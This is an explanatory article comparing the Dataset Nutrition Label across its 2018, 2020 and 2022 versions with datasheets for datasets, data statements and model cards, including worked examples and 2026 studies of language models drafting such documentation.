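# Dataset Nutrition Labels compared with Datasheets for Datasets, Data Statements and Model Cards

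## The dataset nutrition label and the problem it addresses

A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. These examples are the training dataset, and gaps or imbalances in them tend to affect the model. If few of the faces in a dataset have dark skin, a face-recognition system trained on it will usually do worse on dark-skinned people. Translation software similarly picks up gender stereotypes from its training text.

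In 2018, people who found a dataset online had little help in judging it. The most common format for exchanging tables, comma-separated values (.csv), stores the entries without a description of what they mean. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, had published recommendations for adding such descriptions as early as 2015. Holland, Hosny and colleagues noted in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) that few data scientists had adopted them.

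In 2018, four groups proposed standard documents to fill the gap. Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March, with questions for a dataset's creators to answer in writing. The Dataset Nutrition Label followed in May. In October, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe the trained model instead of its data. In December, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman published their proposal for data statements, which record whose language a text dataset contains.

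### The case for a label

The Berkman Klein Center's *The “Dataset Nutrition Label Project” Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019) traces the Label to the 2018 Assembly program, which the Harvard center hosted with the MIT Media Lab. The group behind the Label is now a nonprofit, the Data Nutrition Project. Co-founder Kasia Chmielinski described the idea's origin in Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*. The team was snacking on leftovers while discussing "found data", which people take from the internet with no good way to judge its quality, and the conversation turned to the Nutrition Facts panel on US food packaging. Members noticed that they sometimes hesitated over food without a panel, and thought data scientists might one day hesitate over a dataset without a label. The team built a prototype and wrote a paper in four months.

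Holland and colleagues argue mainly that datasets should be checked earlier. They observed that developers tend to discover a bias after they have built and deployed a model. The developers then have to find the cause and rebuild the model, which may already have done harm. A quick, standard check at the start would let a data scientist repair or drop a poor dataset before starting work on a model.

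Holland and colleagues' evidence that people were skipping this check came from an anonymous online survey. Of those who answered, 47% said they did some analysis of their data before building a model, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for such analysis. When learning to analyse data, 59% had relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves from sources such as tutorials and blogs. Holland and colleagues recommended a more rigorous survey, because theirs had a small reach and drew disproportionately on Americans and Europeans in the private sector. The figures therefore support the claim that many practitioners worked without a standard, but they give no reliable estimate of how many.

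Holland and colleagues cite food labels as evidence that labels change behaviour. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 requires US manufacturers to print a standard panel on certain foods. In the studies they reviewed, more than 80% of consumers reported looking at the panel when deciding what to buy or eat, and only 4% reported never using it. Five years after the law passed, about a third of consumers had stopped buying some food because of what they read on its label. Some researchers doubted that the benefits justified the cost of the mandate, though most found a positive effect. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and the 80% includes people who looked at the panel but didn't change what they bought.

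The "Daily Value", the panel's benchmark for judging each nutrient, confused people. Having a benchmark seemed to help consumers evaluate a product, but they were less sure where it came from and how far to trust it. The team met the same difficulty when it tried to create a benchmark for datasets.

The law also requires food manufacturers to print the panel, whereas no equivalent law covered the Label. Holland and colleagues therefore looked at a voluntary case too, the "Privacy Nutrition Label" that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft designed to summarise how a company handles personal information. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with it than with other formats, and enjoyed the reading more. This is a closer precedent than food, but the results concern how well people read a label they are given, not whether a company would publish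 one unprompted or whether a reader would then choose differently.

### The 2018 prototype

The 2018 Label is a web page that its author builds from self-contained modules. The author uses an application called the label maker to pick the modules that suit the dataset. The software fills in as many fields as it can and flags those a person needs to complete. It saves the result as a .json file, a structured text format that people can also read, and a second application displays the file in the black-on-white style of the nutrition panel on food packaging. The team limited the prototype to tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

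The label had seven modules, and only Metadata was required. Holland and colleagues rated each module on how much manual effort it requires and how much of the underlying data it exposes.

| Module | Contents | Manual effort | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name and format, size, licence, release date, percentage of missing cells, description | High | Low |
| Provenance | Source, authors' contact details, version history | High | Low |
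| Variables | A description in words of each column | High | Medium |
| Statistics | Simple statistics for every column | Low | Medium |
| Pair Plots | Distributions and linear correlations for two columns of the reader's choice | Low | High |
| Probabilistic Model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | Medium | High |
| Ground Truth Correlations | Linear correlations between a column and outside data, such as a census | Medium | High |

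Software can produce the Statistics and Pair Plots modules by itself. People have to write the Metadata, Provenance and Variables modules. The Probabilistic Model and Ground Truth Correlations modules are only partly automatic, because someone must decide what to look for in the data.

One of the team's larger hopes was that a Label might stand in for a dataset its owner will not release, so that outsiders could audit a company's training data without seeing it. But the modules rated as exposing little are the ones the owner writes by hand. To check the owner's description, an auditor would need the modules from which an adversary could, in theory, reconstruct roughly what the dataset contains. Holland and colleagues called this use of the Label a distant possibility and wanted more study of whether it was feasible or even desirable.

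"The Dataset Nutrition Label" tests the modules on Dollars for Docs, a database ProPublica compiled from US government records of payments by drug and medical-device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. In a sample of 500 rows, the Statistics module immediately showed that the drug Xarelto appeared most often and Aciphex least. A user who selected the recipient's state and the payment amount in the Pair Plots module would see California and New York stand out. Both states have large populations, so the sensible next step is to adjust for population, which the module leaves to the user.

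The Probabilistic Model module goes further from the raw records. It uses BayesDB, an open-source platform from MIT, to infer how the columns of a table relate to one another and generate artificial records that fit the pattern. The aim is to learn from sparse data, for example by estimating how likely a payment is in each state for a drug with few entries. The leading states were much the same from drug to drug, with a few exceptions, such as unusually high spending on Xarelto in New Jersey. Holland and colleagues rated this module high for subjectivity and treated its output as a reason to investigate further.

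Ground Truth Correlations is the module most directly concerned with bias. Suppose a developer wants to leave race out of a model and deletes the column that records it. Zip codes (US postal areas) may bring it back in, because people of different races often live in different places. To test for this, the module takes a field such as payment amount, adds it up for each zip code, and compares the totals with demographic figures for the same zip codes from the 2010 US census. The comparison is a Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations:

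r = cov(x, y) / (σₓ σᵧ)

The correlation coefficient runs from −1, where one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, to +1, where both rise together in a straight line. On Dollars for Docs, the module showed a slight positive correlation between payments and whiter zip codes and a slight negative one between payments and rural zip codes. The correlations for spending per person were similar.

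Both correlations are weak and describe places, so they do not establish that white doctors received more money or that race affected a company's decision to pay. They are still useful as a first check, because a developer can take them as a warning that a model trained on these payments could absorb some demographic information through geography.

The check depends on the accuracy of the census. If the census undercounts a group in some areas, the correlations for those areas will be off, and the Label won't show the error. Holland and colleagues warned that bad "ground truth" data could make the comparison futile or even harmful. They suggested building Labels for the ground-truth datasets as well, with room for public comments. That would help, but someone would then have to decide what to check the census against. They also accepted that a Label might fail to prompt the right question.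 Zip code is a well-known proxy for race, but software can miss it if the column is headed "geographic area", and there are many other proxies that nobody has thought to test.

### The 2020 redesign

After the launch, the team asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers for feedback. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), presented at a workshop in 2020, reported their replies. People who evaluate a dataset generally have a project in mind and look for problems that would affect it. Many wanted to deal with flaws in their data but lacked the time or expertise to identify the relevant ones. Because one dataset can be used in any number of systems, no single fixed Label could suit all of the dataset's users.

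This is a serious objection to the 2018 design and to the food analogy behind it, because a missing column may ruin a dataset for one purpose and make no difference for another, whereas the amount of sugar in a food is the same whoever eats it. Chmielinski compared the redesign to gluten and allergen warnings, which matter a great deal to some shoppers and not at all to the rest.

The 2020 Label therefore starts from the user's purpose. It opens on an overview with nine badges, small icons for basic facts such as whether the data describes people, whether it has had an ethical review, who funded it and how often it changes. In a second pane, the user selects a use case, meaning a business or research question, and then a prediction, meaning the modelling task that would answer it. For a 2018 collection of skin images, for example, one prediction task is to identify the diagnosis from a picture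 of a lesion. The Label then shows alerts, which are known issues relevant to that use of the dataset. A third pane holds a longer description, with many questions that the team took from datasheets.

The Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label* explains the colour given to each alert. Red marks an issue with no known mitigation, such as missing data. Yellow marks an issue that can be mitigated, such as a licence restriction that the user can follow. Green marks information that requires no action. For example, the Label for a New York City housing dataset lists predicting the number of rent-stabilised homes in the city as one possible application. A known issue is that some of the counts are estimates, and the Label includes instructions for finding those entries so that users can remove them.

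The team made its other prototypes for state-level figures from the COVID Tracking Project and for two collections of melanoma images. In each case it worked out the use cases and alerts with the dataset's owners and subject specialists. This collaboration is the design's strength, because an alert about estimated rent counts is worth more to a housing researcher than a page of histograms, and software analyzing the table would probably never have produced it. The design's main weakness is that it depends on somebody foreseeing each use. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledged that the Label could miss harms from use cases nobody had listed, and advised users with an unlisted purpose to consult an expert.

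The revised Label replaced the statistical modules, the most distinctive part of the 2018 Label, with written information, though the team said it would probably bring quantitative measures back in a later version. The team also had to see the data to write about it, which made proprietary datasets hard to label. For datasets that keep changing, it could only date the Label and note that much of the content would stay valid as long as the structure of the data stayed the same.

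### The 2022 Label and the project today

The Data Nutrition Project dates the third generation of the Label to 2022, although Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* gives early 2023 as the planned launch. Users no longer have to click through a sequence of choices to reach the warnings. A bar across the top introduces the Label, and basic facts run down the left side. The right side has a matrix of intended and high-risk uses above a list of "inference risks", ways that conclusions from the data could go wrong. The 2022 Label also covers how people cleaned and managed the data, what reviews it went through and which subpopulations it includes.

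*Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a Label is now made. Two of the paper's authors, Matthew Taylor and Chmielinski, belong to the Data Nutrition Project. The paper describes making a Label for SLICE-3D, a dataset of more than 400,000 skin lesion images from seven dermatology centres that was the basis for a 2024 competition in detecting skin cancer. Li and colleagues first filled in the Label Maker, a web form of about 60 questions on ownership, licensing, collection, annotation, ethical review, intended uses and risks. They took their answers from the published description of the dataset, its page on the competition site Kaggle and correspondence with its curators. Two dermatologists with experience in AI reviewed the draft, and Li and colleagues revised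 it until they had dealt with all the comments. The Data Nutrition Project then approved the Label and put it online.

The finished Label lists some serious gaps. The dataset has no record of skin tone, so nobody can check how well it represents darker skin. Benign lesions vastly outnumber malignant ones, some rare cancers are absent, and the images have a lower resolution than an ordinary phone photograph. The Label recommends the data for training triage tools, which sort urgent cases from the rest, and cautions against using it to diagnose rare lesions or to build models for people with dark skin. The Label's colours have changed meaning since 2020, which matters when comparing old and new Labels. Green now means "safe", yellow "risky" and grey "unknown", whereas yellow used to mean that a remedy existed.

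Two Labels of the same generation are easier to compare. Li and colleagues compare the SLICE-3D Label with one for a 2020 collection of more than 30,000 images that doctors took with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. A model built on the older images may suit a dermatologist who uses that instrument every day, whereas the SLICE-3D images are closer to what a patient would send from a phone. The team has wanted to help people make this sort of choice since 2018. Li and colleagues say it is underexplored whether Labels change which datasets people select in practice, or improve the resulting models. They also concede that the process takes expert time that may not be available, and that two authors could label the same dataset differently. The team had hoped to restore automation and quantitative summaries after 2020, but both were still in progress in November 2025.

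The project is small. Its 2024 tax return, republished by Siviq, a site for US nonprofit filings, records revenue of $206,934, expenses of $213,384 and no employees. The organisation pays its executive director by the hour because it cannot afford a full-time one. It offers certified Labels for proprietary datasets, consulting and workshops, but the return shows no income from services that year, and nearly all the revenue came from contributions. The Label Maker attracted more than 100 new users in 2024, who submitted over 120 new Labels. Many of these users were university students learning about data quality, so the count is better evidence that the Label is used in teaching than that dataset publishers have adopted it.

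## What datasheets, data statements and model cards ask for

The Label takes its form from food packaging, and the other three proposals of 2018 take theirs from engineering and medicine. Specialists in those fields already describe components, groups of study participants and test results so that other people can decide how much to rely on them.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. A capacitor's datasheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Real capacitors differ slightly from the textbook ideal, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit can cause trouble in another. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues saw a similar problem in machine learning. Developers use datasets in systems far removed from the setting the data came from, so a flaw that seems minor in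 the data can matter a great deal once a model depends on it.

A datasheet requires a dataset's creators to write down their assumptions and the harm the data might do, which should make them think harder about both. It should also give users enough information to choose data that suits their task. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read the questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, while they can still change their plans. They also hope that a researcher without access to a dataset could use its datasheet to build a similar one.

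Gebru and colleagues published the final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. It has 50 questions in seven groups, and each group ends with room for other comments.

| Group | What the creators explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid for it |
| Composition | What each record represents, how many there are, what is missing or wrong, and whether the data identifies people |
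| Collection process | How and when they gathered the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people described knew and agreed |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | Past uses, other suitable tasks, and tasks to avoid |
| Distribution | Who will get the dataset, how, and under what licence or legal restrictions |
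| Maintenance | Who will host and correct it, and what will happen to older versions |

Many of the questions call for evidence as well as an answer. A creator who answers yes to "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" should also describe how the team asked and reproduce the exact wording that people agreed to. Another such question is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Nine of the 50 questions, including the one on consent, apply only to data about people. Gebru and colleagues count any text that a person wrote as data about people.

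Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet questions over roughly two years. They first answered these for two widely used datasets, which exposed gaps and repetition, and then gave them to product teams at two large US technology companies. The early version had a separate group of questions on legal and ethical considerations. The teams answered such questions more readily when the topics came up at the relevant stage of the work, so Gebru and colleagues broke up the group. They also added a group on uses and reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no.

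The early version of Datasheets for Datasets asked whether a dataset complied with regulations. Lawyers prompted Gebru and colleagues to replace those questions with factual ones that bear on compliance. Creators probably find these easier to answer because they don't have to make a legal judgement, but dataset users still have to work out for themselves whether they may lawfully use the data.

The January 2020 draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" includes a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, released in 2007 for research on face recognition. Gebru and colleagues compiled the datasheet from published sources. Its most useful part is the make-up of the dataset: 77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are White and fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under. These figures come from a study done after the dataset's release, in which crowdworkers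 (people paid for small online tasks) judged age, gender and race from the pictures. The datasheet also explains that the collection has few side views because of the software used to find faces. A developer making a system for schools could see from the age figure that good results on Labeled Faces in the Wild would prove little about how well the system works on children.

The same example contains two answers that are hard to reconcile. Gebru and colleagues advise against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement, yet they describe the risk of harm as "minimal" because the photographs were already public. One table also gives the number of people as 5,649, apparently by mistake. Gebru and colleagues warn in the draft that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. The comparison with electronics is weakest here, because manufacturers can test a capacitor against international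 standards, while dataset creators had no equivalent tests.

Recent proposals keep the questions and build on them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already hold some of what a security reviewer needs, so it adds only a few questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registries. It also recommends that creators record how they filled in missing values and why they chose that method, so that the next user does not have to reconstruct the decision.

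### Data statements

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a practice similar to the standard way that medical researchers and psychologists describe their participants. It was meant for natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language. In medicine, a doctor reading about a drug trial needs to know who took part, because the results may not apply to a patient who is much older or has another illness. Researchers are therefore expected to state who was eligible under the CONSORT guidelines for reporting randomised trials, which 70 medical journals had endorsed by 2017.

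Bender and Friedman argue for data statements because language varies with region, age, social background and other factors. Earlier studies had found, for instance, that speech recognition works better for speakers who resemble those in the training data. Bender and Friedman imagine a US hospital that detects disease outbreaks from Twitter posts and shares its software with a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria. The component that picks out English posts was trained on edited US and British text, so it discards most of the relevant Nigerian posts as "not English", and the Nigerian hospital's doctors end up ordering unnecessary tests. A description of that component's training data would have let the hospital spot the mismatch before relying on the system.

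The first schema, or list of things to record, has nine elements.

| Element | What the writer records |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts the creators selected, and why |
| Language variety | The language and dialect, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California |
| Speaker demographic | Age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the people who produced the language, how many there were, and any speech disorders |
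| Annotator demographic | Similar facts about the people who labelled the data, and their relevant training |
| Speech situation | Time, place and intended audience, and whether people were speaking, signing or writing, with or without a script |
| Text characteristics | Genre and topic |
| Recording quality | Equipment and conditions that affected audio or video |
| Other | Anything else that matters, such as the backgrounds of the people who selected the data |
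| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any earlier datasets that the new one draws on |

The long form of a data statement covers all nine elements and belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset and in the documentation of systems built with it. Any later paper that uses the dataset should include a short form, a 60–100 word summary that points to the full version. Bender and Friedman wanted readers to consider the data afresh each time, even when everyone in the field had used it before.

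Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a data statement takes no more than 2–3 hours once the writer has the information. They based the figure on their two case studies, and Friedman herself supplied the information for one of them. Gathering the information takes longer when a dataset has many speakers and annotators, and asking people about their backgrounds may require approval from an ethics board.

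The other case study, a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets, shows why annotators' backgrounds belong in the record. Each label records an annotator's judgement of whether a tweet contains hate speech and, if so, what type. The curators wanted to find out whether annotators' understanding of hate speech affected the labels and the models trained on them. They used 1,065 crowdworkers, mostly from Europe and the Americas, and 16 experts recruited for their understanding of feminism and how it relates to race. The experts had learned about race and gender through years of activism and private study. Thirteen were women, 11 described themselves as white Europeans, and 15 were native speakers of Danish, while only one was a native speaker of English.

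The tweets, however, were in English, and about 23% of them were reactions to an Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. An experienced activist may recognise a coded insult that most crowdworkers would miss, but may also mistake an Australian joke for abuse when reading in a second language. A model trained on the labels would reproduce both tendencies. The data statement cannot show how large either effect was, but a company considering the labels for moderating an Australian forum could learn from it who had labelled the tweets, although the only information recorded about the crowdworkers is their countries.

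Bender and Friedman expected the schema to change with use. In May 2020 they and Angelina McMillan-Major, a linguist at the University of Washington, ran an online workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted data statements for 29 datasets they had brought. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, report that writers put general background into the curation rationale because it came first, so the second schema opens with a header and an executive summary. Some had used "recording quality" for problems unrelated to recording, such as errors in scanned text and broken links, so the team renamed it "capture quality" and widened its scope.

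The second schema also added elements for preprocessing, limitations, metadata, ethical review and a glossary. It merged speech situation with text characteristics, which left 15 elements. The preprocessing and limitations elements fill the most obvious gaps, because the first schema had no set place to explain how the creators had altered the text or what the dataset was unsuitable for.

Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major wrote *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2021) to explain why each element is included and how to complete it. The executive summary is 60–100 words, the same length as the old short form. The guide advises writers to say plainly when they do not know something, and recommends that someone from outside the project interview the creators, using each element as a question. An outsider is more likely to notice what the creators have taken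 for granted.

In 2024, McMillan-Major and Bender introduced a third schema in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. The new schema added distribution and maintenance, for a total of 17 elements, and reworded the questions so that creators could also use them to plan a dataset. It also replaced "speakers" with "language users", which more clearly includes people who sign. For program-generated text, writers should describe the people whose language was used to train the program, if that information is available. Detailed information will rarely be available for a large language model trained on much of the web.

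### Model cards

Knowing who is in a dataset helps a developer guess where a model will fail, but somebody still has to test the model. Car-safety engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results by age, race and gender. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) argued that machine learning models also needed test results broken down by group. Developers had been releasing models without such results, and the people whom the models failed had to discover the errors themselves.

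A model card is a record of one or two pages with nine sections.

| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses outside the model's scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that could affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them |
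| Evaluation data | The datasets used for testing, and why the developers chose them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how the data is distributed across groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, untested groups and further tests to run |

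The quantitative analyses contain the disaggregated evaluation, which reports performance separately for different groups or conditions. For a model that sorts cases into yes and no, such as a smile detector, the results start from four counts. True positives (TP) are smiles that the detector finds, and false negatives (FN) are smiles that it misses. True negatives (TN) are unsmiling faces that it correctly leaves alone, and false positives (FP) are unsmiling faces that it marks as smiling. Two of the error rates that a card can report are:

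False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

False discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP)

The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling people whom the detector marks as smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of people it marks as smiling who are not.

Here is an invented example. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show older men.

| Group | TP | FP | TN | FN | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
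|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older men | 18 | 12 | 68 | 2 | 12/80 = 15% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Everyone else | 480 | 20 | 380 | 20 | 20/400 = 5% | 20/500 = 4% |
| All | 498 | 32 | 448 | 22 | 32/480 = 6.7% | 32/530 = 6.0% |

Overall, 6% of the reported smiles are wrong and the detector is right about 94.6% of the photographs, but for older men, 40% of the reported smiles are wrong. The 6% figure doesn't show this because older men account for just 30 of the 530 reported smiles.

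The false discovery rate also depends on how often people in a group smile. In the example, only 20 of the 100 older men are smiling. If the detector's false positive rate for them fell to 5%, the same as for everyone else, it would make four false reports alongside 18 correct ones, and the false discovery rate would still be 18%. A reader needs both rates to tell whether the detector handles a group's faces badly or the group smiles less in the test photographs. Small samples also make these rates uncertain, which is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. With 30 reported smiles, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from about 25% to 58%.

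Which error matters most depends on the use, and people can disagree about it. In surveillance, for example, Mitchell and colleagues note that operators may care most about the people the system misses, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. They recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized. Some definitions of fairness correspond directly to these rates. "Equality of opportunity", for example, requires the same false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), for every group.

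Results for single groups can still hide problems that affect people who belong to more than one. Mitchell and colleagues cite a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others brought against General Motors in 1976 for discriminating against Black women. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men in its factories. The judges reasoned that because it hired many women and many Black people, it could not have discriminated. A model card should therefore also give results for combinations of groups, such as by age and gender.

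Mitchell and colleagues did this for a real smile detector, which they trained and tested on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. They found that the false discovery rate was "much higher" for older men than for the other groups, so the smiles it reported on older men were more likely to be wrong. The gap was smaller than in the invented example, since all the error rates on the card are between 4% and 14%. Men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggested further training with pictures of older men. They thought the model was better suited to finding "fun moments" in a photo collection than to uses where an absent smile matters, and the card rules out using it to detect emotion.

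The card lists race and skin type as relevant factors but gives no results for either, because CelebA does not record them. Annotators sorted people into the card's age and gender groups by appearance, with only two categories for each. A developer can break down results only by what the test data records, so the lack of skin-tone records in SLICE-3D creates the same problem. The card also defines the false discovery rate so confusingly that a reader could mistake it for the false positive rate.

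Mitchell and colleagues' second card covers a model that scores how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. They tested two versions on artificial sentences that differed only in the group they named, because real comments about some groups are disproportionately hostile. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual". The developers had made the results much more even across groups by version 5, so a card for version 1 would have misled anyone using the later model. The artificial sentences cover only a narrow range of comments. The training data is proprietary, and the card says only that it consists of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers.

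## Where the four proposals agree and differ

All four documents help someone decide whether a dataset or model suits a purpose. The 2018 and 2020 versions of the Dataset Nutrition Label differ enough to need separate columns.

| | 2018 Label | 2020 Label | Datasheet | Data statement | Model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes | A dataset | A dataset | A dataset | A language dataset | A trained model |
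| Writer | Anyone with the data | The project's team, with the dataset's owners | The dataset's creators | The dataset's creators | The model's developers |
| Main reader | Data scientists and analysts | Data scientists with a use in mind | Dataset creators and users | Researchers and developers in language technology | Developers, adopters and policymakers |
| Format | Web page of modules | Web page with three panes | Answers to set questions | Prose under set headings | Text and test results in nine sections |
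| Length | Depends on the modules | Overview, with detail on request | Up to 50 answers | Full statement plus 60–100 words | One or two pages |
| Automated share | Two of seven modules fully, two partly | Little | None, on principle | None proposed | Test results only |
| Kind of data | Tables under 10,000 rows | Tables and images | Any | Language | Any |

The 2022 Label is like the 2020 one in most of these respects, but outside authors can now write a Label through an online form.

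### What the authors made of one another's work

The groups knew of one another's work in 2018, and Holland and colleagues called their approach "different, yet complementary" to datasheets and data statements. One difference was that they expected a dataset's creators to write its datasheet, whereas anyone could make a Label.

Bender and Friedman discussed datasheets and the Label under the heading "Converging Proposals". They considered datasheets the closest to their own data statements, and matched the datasheet's section on motivation to their "curation rationale". They thought having several starting points would make the discussion more fruitful.

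The proposals can also be used together. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding the data statement's questions to the datasheet of a language dataset. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Gebru, say a model card could come with a datasheet, a Label or a data statement for the model's data. The Label's team went furthest, reusing datasheet questions in the 2020 Label and turning many of the answers into alerts. A completed datasheet could therefore supply much of the material for a Label.

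The proposals also share a difficulty, because information about people is both useful and sensitive. Gebru and colleagues note that dataset creators often need demographic labels to find bias, but privacy rules may prevent them from having any. Bender and Friedman warn that details about a small group of annotators could compromise their privacy, and suggest asking permission or giving ranges instead of exact values. Mitchell and colleagues prefer race and gender labels that people chose for themselves. Where these don't exist, they want the model card to say that someone else assigned the labels based on appearance.

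### Automatic generation or writing as reflection

The proposals disagree most clearly over automation. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to think carefully about what they are doing, and creators could skip that thinking if a program filled in the form. Software that analyses a finished dataset also runs too late to change how they collected the data.

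The first argument for automation is that it saves time. Gebru and colleagues concede that a datasheet will always take time and that organisations will have to change their workflows and incentives to accommodate it. Holland and colleagues wanted to guarantee a minimum of basic checks, which would particularly help newcomers to the field. Software also counts missing values more reliably than people remember them, and the count doesn't depend on the creator's candour. Chmielinski and colleagues also considered automated tools as a way to label data that owners would not share. They described the 2020 Label as "semi-automated", although people wrote most of its content.

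To some extent, the two sides are discussing different parts of a document. A program can count the missing cells in a table, but usually only the dataset's creator can explain why they are missing. Language models have made this division less clear because they can draft the explanation too, if someone has recorded the facts. Three studies from 2026 measured how well they do this.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) built one tool that rearranges an existing model card to fit the standard sections and another that drafts a card from a model's files and any associated paper. They tried both on 48 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Rearranging worked well, as the median card lost 4.5% of its separate pieces of information and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text. Of the 48 cards drafted from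 scratch, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the median card among the rest had one inaccurate section. Typical mistakes were speculation and citations that did not support the text. The drafts differed most from the human-written cards in sections that call for interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, and the associated paper was the most important input. The tool would have the least information for models with no paper and a sparse repository, which are the models that most need a card.

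*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested drafting on a larger scale, with 2,541 entries that each link a paper to its code and its Hugging Face page. Ten language models used the paper alone to write model cards and data cards, which are similar to datasheets but less detailed. All ten did worse on data cards than on model cards. The best one scored 4.30 out of 5 on data cards and 4.55 on model cards. *MetaGAI* attributes the gap to the papers, which often treat datasets as secondary and include little about privacy or maintenance. On average, the drafts filled more than 70% of the expected fields on explicitly stated subjects such as model details, but fewer than half on ethical considerations and maintenance.

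Language models also wrote the reference cards in this study and did the scoring, so the results partly measure agreement between models. Two human annotators rated samples of the reference cards between about 3.7 and 4.5 out of 5, so the cards are a reasonable but imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating machine-written cards as drafts under human oversight.

The third study concerns Croissant, a metadata format that records facts about a dataset in fixed fields that software can search and check. The large repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support it. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required a Croissant file covering responsible-AI topics with every dataset submitted in 2026. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could fill in the format's 30 fields by reading the paper that introduced a dataset.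 Ten of the fields hold basic facts such as the name and licence, and 20 cover responsible-AI topics such as collection methods and limitations.

Arda and colleagues collected 602 papers and had 22 volunteers check a language model's answers for 102 of them. They then ran 24 extraction systems on 88 of the checked papers. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. Dividing the work into several steps made the results worse. With the same model, the one-pass method left 2.4% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, while the four multi-step designs left between 10.9% and 14.8% empty.

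The most common errors in the first drafts that the volunteers checked were incomplete answers, at 43%. About 20% of the errors were facts in the wrong field, and about 10% were hallucinations. A fixed field does not guarantee a consistent answer, because some fields confused the volunteers too. They could not agree whether a dataset's "publisher" was the website hosting it, the conference or the authors' institution.

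The papers' omissions are the best evidence for Gebru and colleagues' position. In the 102 checked papers, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no documented answer, compared with 11.9% of the basic ones. Fewer than a quarter of all 602 papers explained how the creators filled in missing values or when they collected the data. Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't recover decisions that nobody recorded, so creators have to write their decisions down, preferably as they make them.

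None of the three studies measured whether creators think less about their data when they only have to correct a draft. When Arda and colleagues had people recheck ten papers starting from a different model's drafts, the results still tilted somewhat towards that model, so reviewers may accept wording they would not have chosen themselves. It would make sense for creators to answer the questions about purpose, collection and consent before they begin, and for software to add the counts and draft the routine sections later.

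### Quick summary or full account

A short document suits someone choosing among many datasets. Holland and colleagues wanted data scientists to compare several quickly before choosing one to study closely, and reading 50 answers about each of 20 datasets would take too long.

The argument for a full account is that anyone writing a summary has to guess what readers will need. They might omit the exact wording of a consent form as unnecessary detail, but a company would need that wording if it later wanted to use the data for something the form did not mention. By then, the people who collected the data may no longer be available to ask.

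Bender and Friedman ask for both a short and a long data statement, with the short form pointing to the long one. The 2020 Label similarly pairs an overview with a longer description. The drawback is that somebody has to write the full account first.

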